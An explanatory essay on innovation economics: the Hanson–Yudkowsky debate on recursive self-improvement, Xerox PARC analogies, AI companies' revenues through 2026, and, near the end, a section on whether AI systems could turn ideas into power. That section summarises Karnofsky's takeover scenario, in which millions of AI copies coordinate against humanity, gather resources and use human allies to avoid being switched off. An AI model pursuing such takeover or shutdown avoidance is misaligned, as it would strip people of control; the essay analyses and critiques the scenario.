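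The Star illustrates his point. Its designers had most of the big ideas behind the modern desktop but missed smaller things that mattered to buyers, such as a spreadsheet. Outside companies and their customers supplied much of what the IBM PC needed. UberTool would miss even more than the Star's designers did, because a firm that hides its tools has few users to learn from.

Teece argues that inventors lack factories and a sales force, which a rich company can often hire or buy. In Hanson's explanation, the missing ingredient is accumulated small insights, which are scattered among thousands of people and hard to buy all at once. Xerox had plenty of money and factories, so Hanson's explanation fits the Star better than it fits EMI's scanner, which hospitals wanted from the start.

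### Leaks and suppliers

Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Six of them are easy to match with events at Xerox and its rivals:

| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of information | Smaller, because rivals copy the best work | Apple's visits to PARC |
| Dependence on suppliers | Smaller, because the suppliers gain too | Cheaper memory chips, which helped PARC and everyone else |
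| Shared standards | Smaller, because rivals can use what leaks out | Ethernet |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | Xerox's copier patents before 1975 |
| Earlier wins that help with later ones | Larger | Microsoft's sales of Windows to owners of MS-DOS computers |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger, because one firm may get them right | Canon's printer cartridge |

In Hanson's reading of history, the form of life that won on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaks, which became much harder to prevent.

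Mansfield's evidence on how quickly rivals copy supports him for products on sale. But UberTool would hide its methods, and companies find methods easier to keep secret than products. A firm that sold nothing important might keep its lead longer than Xerox did.

Dependence on suppliers would still limit a team with better tools. In a 1999 essay that he reused in the debate, Hanson argued that people who imagine the future picture small groups as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but less so than groups that trade with the rest of the world. To take over the economy, a small team would need a technology whose progress depended only on advances the team could make itself.

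### Yudkowsky's reply: gains that produce further gains

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the economy. He explained the failure by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits caused by each split is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of only 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes.

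For a team that improves its own tools, *k* is the size of the next gain that each gain makes possible. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler that makes programs faster and is run on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find improvements worth another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2, and the total can never exceed

20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%

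More generally, if the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

g × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

Here is what happens to a first gain of 20% at three values of *k* (the last two are invented for illustration):

| Rounds | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 82% | 122% |
| 10 | 25% | 130% | 319% |
| 50 | 25% | 199% | about 23,300% |

The team improves a lot with a *k* of 0.9 but will never gain more than 200%, whereas its gains have no limit if *k* is 1.1.

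Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's *k* was far below 1, because his tools helped with only a small part of the work of inventing new tools. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, a gain he expected to be 20% would be 2%. His tools also couldn't make an ordinary user as capable as Engelbart.

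Dependence on others reduces *k* further. A team that produces only 1% of the progress it uses will gain 0.5% overall from a 50% improvement in its own work. Engelbart's group bought its computers from companies whose engineers it could not speed up. Yudkowsky also accepted that inventors rarely capture much of the value they create, and wondered whether Einstein had died with even 0.1% of the value he created.

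Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a different mouse, one that raised its user's IQ by a point with every click. The user could soon design a better mouse, which would make the user smarter still. An AI that could do AI research would be in a similar position. Its way of thinking is software, so it could redesign that software, and each new version would carry out the next redesign. It might also take over work for which a human team relies on thousands of outside engineers. Both changes would raise *k*, and Yudkowsky expected them to cause a jump that took weeks or hours.

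### How well the two arguments hold up

Nobody had measured *k* for Engelbart's group or for anything like it. Yudkowsky put the benefit of a computer at 10%, and Hanson asked whether he believed that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the benefit that goes into making still better tools. This is a good distinction, but the 10% is still a guess, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading a great deal into a single paper by Engelbart.

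Hanson also asked why only changes to a mind should count as "recursive". Writing and science changed how people made later discoveries without altering anyone's brain. Yudkowsky answered that changes nearer the root have larger effects. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that *k* would be above 1.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is the awkward case for Yudkowsky. It followed rules of thumb, some of which could change the program's rules, including themselves. It became champion at Traveller, a war game about space fleets, without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people solve many problems at once, while Lenat concluded that it knew too little about the world. Either way, a program can rewrite itself and still have a *k* below 1.

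A *k* above 1 doesn't guarantee speed, either. At 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's reactor doubled in two minutes because each round lasted about a tenth of a second. If each round took a year, because researchers had to build new chips or wait for experiments, doubling would take more than a thousand years.

Leaks matter just as much when *k* is high. A team that starts at a productivity of 100 and improves at the rate in the last column of the table reaches 419 after ten rounds. A rival that learned nothing from the team and made no progress of its own would still be at 100. A rival that copied everything one round late would be at 372, leaving the team only 13% ahead. Both would be improving explosively, but neither could push the other out of most industries. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on improvements staying local as well as building on one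 another. He argued that they would stay local because AI systems with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements.

Engelbart's case is also too weak a test of Hanson's argument. As Hanson acknowledges, Engelbart never tried to keep his tools secret or to take over anything, and a group that loses its funding may fail for reasons unrelated to *k*. PARC is arguably a better test. It had Xerox's money, some of Engelbart's own people and excellent tools that its researchers used every day. It still didn't get far ahead of the rest of the industry, partly because it showed its work to so many visitors and partly because it needed other companies to make memory cheap. This is decent evidence that human teams with better software cannot do what UberTool planned, but much weaker evidence about software that does the research itself.

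### Who predicted better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, went through the debate looking for predictions that later events could settle. Its main verdicts were:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
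| Would AI systems find it easy to share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI help with others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What would matter most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, and its strongest evidence is about computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human. But the computing power used to train leading systems doubled roughly every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the important advances depended on it.

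Several readers disputed the verdicts on sharing. They pointed out that companies usually train each new language model from scratch, and that there is no easy way to transfer what one model has learned to another with a different training history. Others replied that researchers do combine models, or train one on another's output. Both sides have a point, because ideas about how to build a model spread easily even when what a particular model has learned does not. One reader credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner and expecting very general designs, and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their output.

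The two men also disagreed about how much an AI would need from human culture. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, which Yudkowsky claimed as support for his view that an AI would need little. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models then took the opposite approach and learned from an enormous amount of human writing. More recently, companies have added long periods of practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the most capable systems now use both methods.

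The questions about sharing and computing power matter most for UberTool, and Hanson did better on these. An AI company in 2026 still depends on outside chip makers, and several companies have models close to the best. But none of the essay's questions tests Yudkowsky's central claim, which is about a system that can do AI research. Such a system did not exist in 2023, and AI companies have since begun giving their own models a growing share of that research, starting with programming, as Engelbart recommended. It is no longer safe to assume that *k* will stay as low as it was for a mouse and a text editor.

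No leading AI company has followed UberTool's plan of selling almost nothing until it is ready to enter every industry. Training a leading model costs far more than the millions Hanson imagined, and selling access to the current model helps pay for the next.

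## Who has profited from AI models, 2017–2026

In June 2017 eight researchers published the transformer, a design for AI models that they had developed at Google. By the end of 2023 all eight had left the company, and OpenAI had used their design to build ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience. Google still owned chips, data centres and products with billions of users, and it was soon back among the leaders, though people often compare its loss with Xerox's.

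By late 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, was making the largest profits from AI. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, were also earning a lot. OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, had very large revenue, but neither had yet reported a profitable year.

### Google and the transformer

A transformer is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, giving the most weight to the tokens most relevant to its meaning. In "the printer jammed because it was old", the numbers for "it" depend heavily on "printer" and very little on "the". Researchers call this step attention. The network repeats it through many layers, then predicts the next token. Earlier networks processed a sentence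 one word at a time and tended to lose information from much earlier words. A transformer processes all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, so companies could train far larger models on far more text.

Google added a transformer model called BERT to its search engine in 2019, so it did profit from the invention in a product it already had, as Xerox did with the laser printer. It also built a chatbot, LaMDA, which it announced in 2021 but did not open to the general public. This caution made some commercial sense, because Google earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might give people fewer reasons to search.

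OpenAI had no such business to protect. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the service reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users by January. Google released its own chatbot in March. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer had been leaving Google. Several founded companies, including Cohere and Character.AI, and one joined OpenAI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the eight.

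Google then caught up. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. He paused work on advertising, shopping and health products so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. By October 2026 Google's Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's search revenue was 12% higher than a year earlier, so chatbots had not yet ruined the business that had made Google cautious.

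The comparison with PARC therefore fits only about the first six years. Xerox's sales force and factories were wrong for a cheap personal computer, but Google's chips, data centres and users were well suited to a chatbot. Google had invented the technology, as EMI had with the CT scanner, but it could also enter the market late and still compete, as General Electric could.

### How quickly rivals catch up

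Anyone could read the 2017 paper, and patents have done little to stop imitation. According to Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), much AI research may count as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent, and patent examiners work more slowly than the field moves. The three consider secrecy more important, since a company can keep its parameters, training data and methods to itself. Much of the skill of training a model is also not covered in textbooks, so newcomers have to learn it by working with people who already have it.

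But those people change jobs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and launched its Claude model in early 2023, months after ChatGPT, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

A rival can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model from Meta on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, at a total cost of less than $600. Later that year Gudibande and colleagues tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and found that they picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to improve a model, but it probably won't let a weak laboratory catch up with a strong one.

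Together, these leaks make the imitation lag short. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate it at about four months for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. GE took about four years to release a competitor to EMI's scanner. The four-month estimate is based on what the models can do, though, and a business that has built its software around one company's model may take much longer to switch.

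Even a short lead is worth a lot if customers spend enough during it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. At that rate, four months bring in $22.6 billion. (This counts all of Anthropic's models, old and new, and takes no account of costs.)

Customers do seem to pay heavily for the best models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money, as Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports. If so, closed models do two-thirds of the work for 96% of the money, and for the same amount of work they collect

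(96 ÷ 2/3) / (4 ÷ 1/3) = 144 / 12 = 12 times as much

Mozilla campaigns for open software, and "work" is hard to measure. Customers may also use closed models for harder jobs. But even if the true ratio is only four or five, many customers are turning down a much cheaper option.

Users who don't need the newest model have gained from a steep fall in prices. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A firm that processed a billion tokens a month could have cut its monthly bill from $20,000 to $70. Better chips and smaller models lowered sellers' costs, and competition made sellers pass the savings on.

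Lower prices don't always reduce revenue, because customers use more. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models, said usage had increased, and told investors further cuts were possible.

### Who owns what a model needs

**Chips.** Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and now sells them to other companies.

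Nvidia depends on suppliers of its own, and its commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. It attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. This would fit Teece's later argument that bottlenecks move, in this case from processors towards memory, though one quarter's forecast is weak evidence.

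**Data centres.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the largest data centres. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing with six partners over about a decade, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Google is to get about $114.5 billion of this, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it goes unused. Under Teece's theory, one would expect such terms for an expensive, specialized asset.

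The cloud companies also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Some of what Anthropic pays them for computing may therefore be money they invested, which would make demand for cloud services look stronger than it would be without their investment. But their shares also give them part of any gain Anthropic makes, just as Xerox's shares in Apple gave it part of Apple's gain in 1980.

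Power generation is a generic asset in Teece's terms, because a power station can sell to anyone, and utilities and independent power companies own nearly all of it. But a new connection to the grid can take years, so AI companies have begun to make the long-term commitments that specialized assets usually require. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gave the owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it.

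**Users.** In late 2025, OpenAI had about 800 million monthly users and Anthropic had about 20 million. Google can reach even more people through search and Android phones, without persuading them to try a new company.

Anthropic is much stronger among business customers. Before selling shares, it disclosed that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September 2026 (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*).

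Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token. Xerox similarly charged by the copy for the 914, but its patents kept rivals out for years, while Anthropic's customers can switch to OpenAI or Google. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many large ones had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has made ten-year commitments to its suppliers while relying on revenue from customers who have committed to much less.

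**Regulatory standing.** Banks, hospitals and law firms hold the licences in their fields and have to answer for mistakes. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) calls some of what they own "accountability assets", meaning things meant to defend a decision afterwards. If an AI model recommends turning down a loan, the bank needs records of how it reached its decision and a person who can justify it to a regulator, and a better model supplies neither. AI companies can develop safety procedures and a reputation with governments, but the customer usually holds the licence.

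### Revenue and profit

The latest figures differ in period and in reliability:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Published results, unaudited |
| Google Cloud | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | $30.7 billion | Operating profit of $11.1 billion | Published results, unaudited |
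| Anthropic | Half-year to 30 June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Operating loss of $0.7 billion | Share prospectus; half-year accounts are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Unknown | Company figure, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Year 2025 | $13 billion | Net loss of about $39 billion | Audited accounts, but public only through unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion a year | Unknown | One unnamed source |

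Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue in roughly the same months. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of sales as net profit.

Google Cloud's operating profit tripled in a year and came to 36% of its revenue. Not all of this profit is due to AI, since the business also rents out ordinary storage and databases. Amazon's cloud business already had an operating profit of $11.4 billion on $33 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

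Google is also spending heavily on AI. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors it might spend up to $205 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. In the third quarter it paid out $9.1 billion more in cash than it took in, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Companies spread the cost of a data centre over several years when they calculate profit, so their profits look better than their cash flow while they are building quickly. If demand for AI disappoints, some of today's profit figures will prove too optimistic.

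Anthropic's operating loss fell from 184% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents of every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter they cost about $5 billion, which would be 29 cents of every dollar if Anthropic measured both periods in the same way.

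Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. The charge arose because investors had lent the company money on terms that let them take shares instead of repayment, and that right became more valuable as Anthropic did. Anthropic also reported an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes about $2.3 billion of costs that the ordinary operating loss includes.

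OpenAI has published much less. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* reports that about $30 billion of its net loss was again an accounting charge, and that the loss was $8 billion without restructuring and other non-cash items. The press reports do not explain why that figure is so much smaller than the $21 billion gap between spending and revenue.

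The $50 billion for October 2026 is annualised revenue, a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, but Reuters's source expected it to reach $70 billion only by the end of the year. Either figure would mean very fast growth from the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in March, but neither measures profit.

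People can profit from a company that loses money. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares at $83 each, for over $1.9 billion. They kept about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at that price. Xerox's researchers had to leave and found their own companies to earn anything comparable, and very few did.

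### How predictions from Teece's theory have fared

Azoulay and colleagues made the best-known attempt to apply Teece's theory to AI. They expected secrecy and patents to fail as lasting protection, so that the outcome would depend on six complementary assets:

- computers for training models
- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare models
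- large amounts of data that are not public
- information from users that helps to improve the model

Big technology companies held most of these chips in 2024. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, at a cost of about $10 billion. Azoulay and colleagues therefore predicted that a few established companies would control the leading models. Newcomers would have to build applications on these models, as app developers do on smartphones.

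They were right that few companies could afford to compete, and right about the value of computing capacity, as Anthropic's $500 billion of commitments shows. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are newcomers compared with Google and Microsoft, sell leading models of their own. The established companies rented them computers and bought their shares instead of confining them to applications. This is closer to the contracts and minority stakes that Teece recommended when an innovator is badly placed to own an asset outright.

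Azoulay and colleagues also thought that open models would depend on a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that gave models away to hurt its rivals. But some of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 came from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and had no social network or cloud business.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) works out when a leading company would want to publish technical details of its AI model. In its mathematical model, publishing makes it cheaper for other firms to adapt the leader's AI model to their own uses, but it can also help a competitor's. The experience that firms gain also affects which AI model they choose later. The leader therefore has to weigh quicker adoption now against stronger competition later. Xerox made a similar choice when it published the Ethernet specification but kept its filing and printing protocols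 to itself.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (April 2026) argues that models are already interchangeable and that their prices are approaching zero. On this view, the companies that train them cannot keep much of the value, which goes to the cloud companies and to firms with their own data, customers and reputation.

The prediction about cloud companies looks sound so far, but the one about the laboratories was wrong for 2026. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of that year, $11.5 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Customers who thought all models were the same would hardly have paid so much when open models were available for a small fraction of the price. The prediction could still come true later, since revenue is not profit and Anthropic's customers are free to leave.

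Three other papers make a narrower claim about firms that build specialised products on top of general models. *Going Headless?* (2026) observes that leading models can often summarise documents or extract facts from them with ordinary prompting. A firm that sells only this has almost no protection against imitation, so it needs to own a cospecialized asset, one that the AI makes more useful and that makes the AI more trustworthy. *Redrawing the AI Map* applies the same reasoning to responsibility for decisions. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) proposes a way to score an organisation's readiness to use AI, and predicts that the lasting advantage will lie in the links between a model and the business around it, which belong to many different providers.

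This narrower claim is more convincing, because an improved general model can suddenly make a specialised firm's product obsolete. The laboratories' revenue is consistent with it, since some of that revenue probably comes at such firms' expense. But these arguments are theoretical, and a proper test would compare the profits of many specialised firms with and without such assets.

Anthropic's success, like the Star's failure, has two possible explanations, and it is easy to favor the one that suits the theory. Its models may be harder to copy than a four-month lag suggests, or it may have quickly built complementary assets. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic makes a widely used programming tool, Claude Code, and has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers install its models. These engineers begin to resemble the service force Xerox built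 for its copiers.

### What investors expect the laboratories to earn

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, including private sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors were not paying for its profits to date. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their valuations from earlier that year, $852 billion and $965 billion respectively.

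He assumes each company's revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years while its cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment, rises from −10% to 25%. After that, its cash flow grows by 2% a year for ever. He discounts future cash flows at 15% a year, the return investors want. He then finds the year-ten revenue at which the discounted cash flows add up to the company's price.

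For OpenAI the answer is $1,321 billion a year, up from a starting rate of $24 billion. A 25% margin on that is about $330 billion in cash, and everything after year ten would then be worth

330 × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) ≈ $2,590 billion

in year ten. Dividing by 1.15¹⁰, or 4.05, gives about $640 billion today. Three-quarters of OpenAI's value therefore depends on what happens after the mid-2030s. For comparison, Xerox's hold on plain-paper copying lasted a little over ten years.

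On the same assumptions, Anthropic would need $1.469 trillion a year. If investors would accept a 10% return and margins reached 40%, the two companies together would need $733 billion a year instead of $2.79 trillion. The result is too sensitive to these assumptions to show whether the prices were reasonable, but it does show that the laboratories must keep high margins for a very long time in a business where open models follow within months.

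Peterson therefore looks for other ways they might earn money. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed charging for results and licensing technology, and the company has taken a stake in Thrive Holdings. A laboratory might also ask for royalties on a drug its model helped discover. But a pharmaceutical company would still have to run the clinical trials, win approval and sell the drug to doctors, so it could bargain for a large share of the profit.

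## Whether AI systems could turn ideas into power

If an AI model discovered a drug, the laboratory that owned the model and the drug company would divide the profit under a contract that a court would enforce. Some people who study AI worry about a much worse outcome, in which a huge number of capable AI systems use their own ideas to overrule humans. Those systems would need many things that PARC's researchers lacked.

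### Power and profit

Power is the ability to get one's way even when others resist. Profit can help, but an organization can have one without the other. Xerox was very profitable in the early 1970s, but the Federal Trade Commission, which sold nothing, forced it to license its patents to its rivals.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several meanings of "power" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. It can mean power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, or the capacity to act, for example to find food and shelter and build a decent life. Writers on AI takeover usually mean resources that help with almost any goal, such as money or advanced technology.

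Bales points out that these writers have mostly argued that AI systems could gain vast resources, and have said much less about why people would then lose control. One party can gain power without another losing it. A good basketball coach, for example, has a lot of power over the players, who agree to it because it makes them better. Bales thinks AI systems could disempower people in several ways, the most extreme being to take over the decisions that shape civilisation. But the most radical outcomes would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

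### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could defeat all of humanity. He leaves the question of why they might do so to other essays. He supposes that AI systems are working together against people and considers how the conflict would go.

Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same chips to run a great many copies. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train the system and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run each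 copy:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

If the training took a year, the chips could then run about 317 million copies at once. The world has around 5 billion people of working age, so this would be like adding 6% to its workforce, with all the new workers at one company.

Karnofsky chose these figures for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same chips would run only about 32 million copies. He notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies rather than fewer, since training would also take more computing, but the AI would arrive later.

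The copies could then earn money to rent computers for more copies, and look for ways to run more of them on each computer. Karnofsky thinks their economy might become at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AI systems by switching the computers off, though he agrees that this would make things harder for them. By then, people would be using AI throughout the economy because it was profitable, and some AI systems could find human allies to hold property and computers for them. He also argues that AI systems could be dangerous without bodies, just as we would be right to worry about a vast population of skilled people on another planet who had an internet connection and wanted to bring down civilisation.

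The estimate of numbers is better supported than the step from numbers to resources, because today's models also cost far more to train than to run. Karnofsky says it "seems quite possible" that such a population would quickly become very rich, but PARC had many of the country's best computer scientists, and Xerox earned little from most of what they invented.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption

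The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of AI methods, the release of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society as separate stages. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

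Electric power did little for factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. To gain much from electricity, owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines, reorganise the work and change how they hired and trained people, all of which took a lot of trial and error.

Safety concerns cause further delays. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions could partly reflect what doctors already suspected.

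Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that vague talk of "superintelligence" has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" about advanced AI. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and think more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI systems. They later summarised their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that a long chain of causes lies between what an AI can do and its effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arise only when somebody deploys it.

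They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, and don't claim to have proved it. Several of their best examples come from hospitals, insurers and courts, which are unusually cautious. Other customers have moved much faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, whereas electrification was gradual.

A deeper problem is that electricity was of no use in factories until their owners decided what to do with it. Karnofsky is worried about AI systems that make such decisions themselves, and we can learn little about those systems from the history of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people decide how much authority to give an AI and can choose to give it very little. This is true, but Karnofsky predicts that people will give AI more authority because they will benefit from doing so.

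### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can do anything a person can do through a computer.

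He rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help much. Amodei asks what the planes would be if intelligence were plentiful, and lists five answers:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time |
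| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | A square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors |

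PARC ran into at least two of these obstacles. Its researchers could not make the Alto cheap until other companies had lowered the price of memory, and they could not sell anything that Xerox's executives didn't want to sell.

Amodei expects most of the limits to loosen over time. Clever researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the bigger particle accelerator that physics needs. He also thinks some delays come from a shortage of insight. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. He believes discoveries of that kind could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

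Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his optimism warrants some caution, but his follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is much darker. In it, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects something like this within a year or two and thinks governments, technology companies and the public are badly underestimating the dangers.

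One item on Amodei's list depends on the AI behaving well, since clinical trial rules slow down an AI only if it obeys them. He acknowledges that he is assuming an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people, and says an AI without such scruples is a different subject.

### How a bottleneck limits the whole

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much the slow parts of a job limit the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 days and an AI can do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and goes only about 3.6 times faster.

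In general, if an AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, then

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With *f* at 0.8, even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project go more than five times faster, because somebody would still need 20 days for the rest. The results for other values are:

| Share of the work the AI can speed up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
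|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
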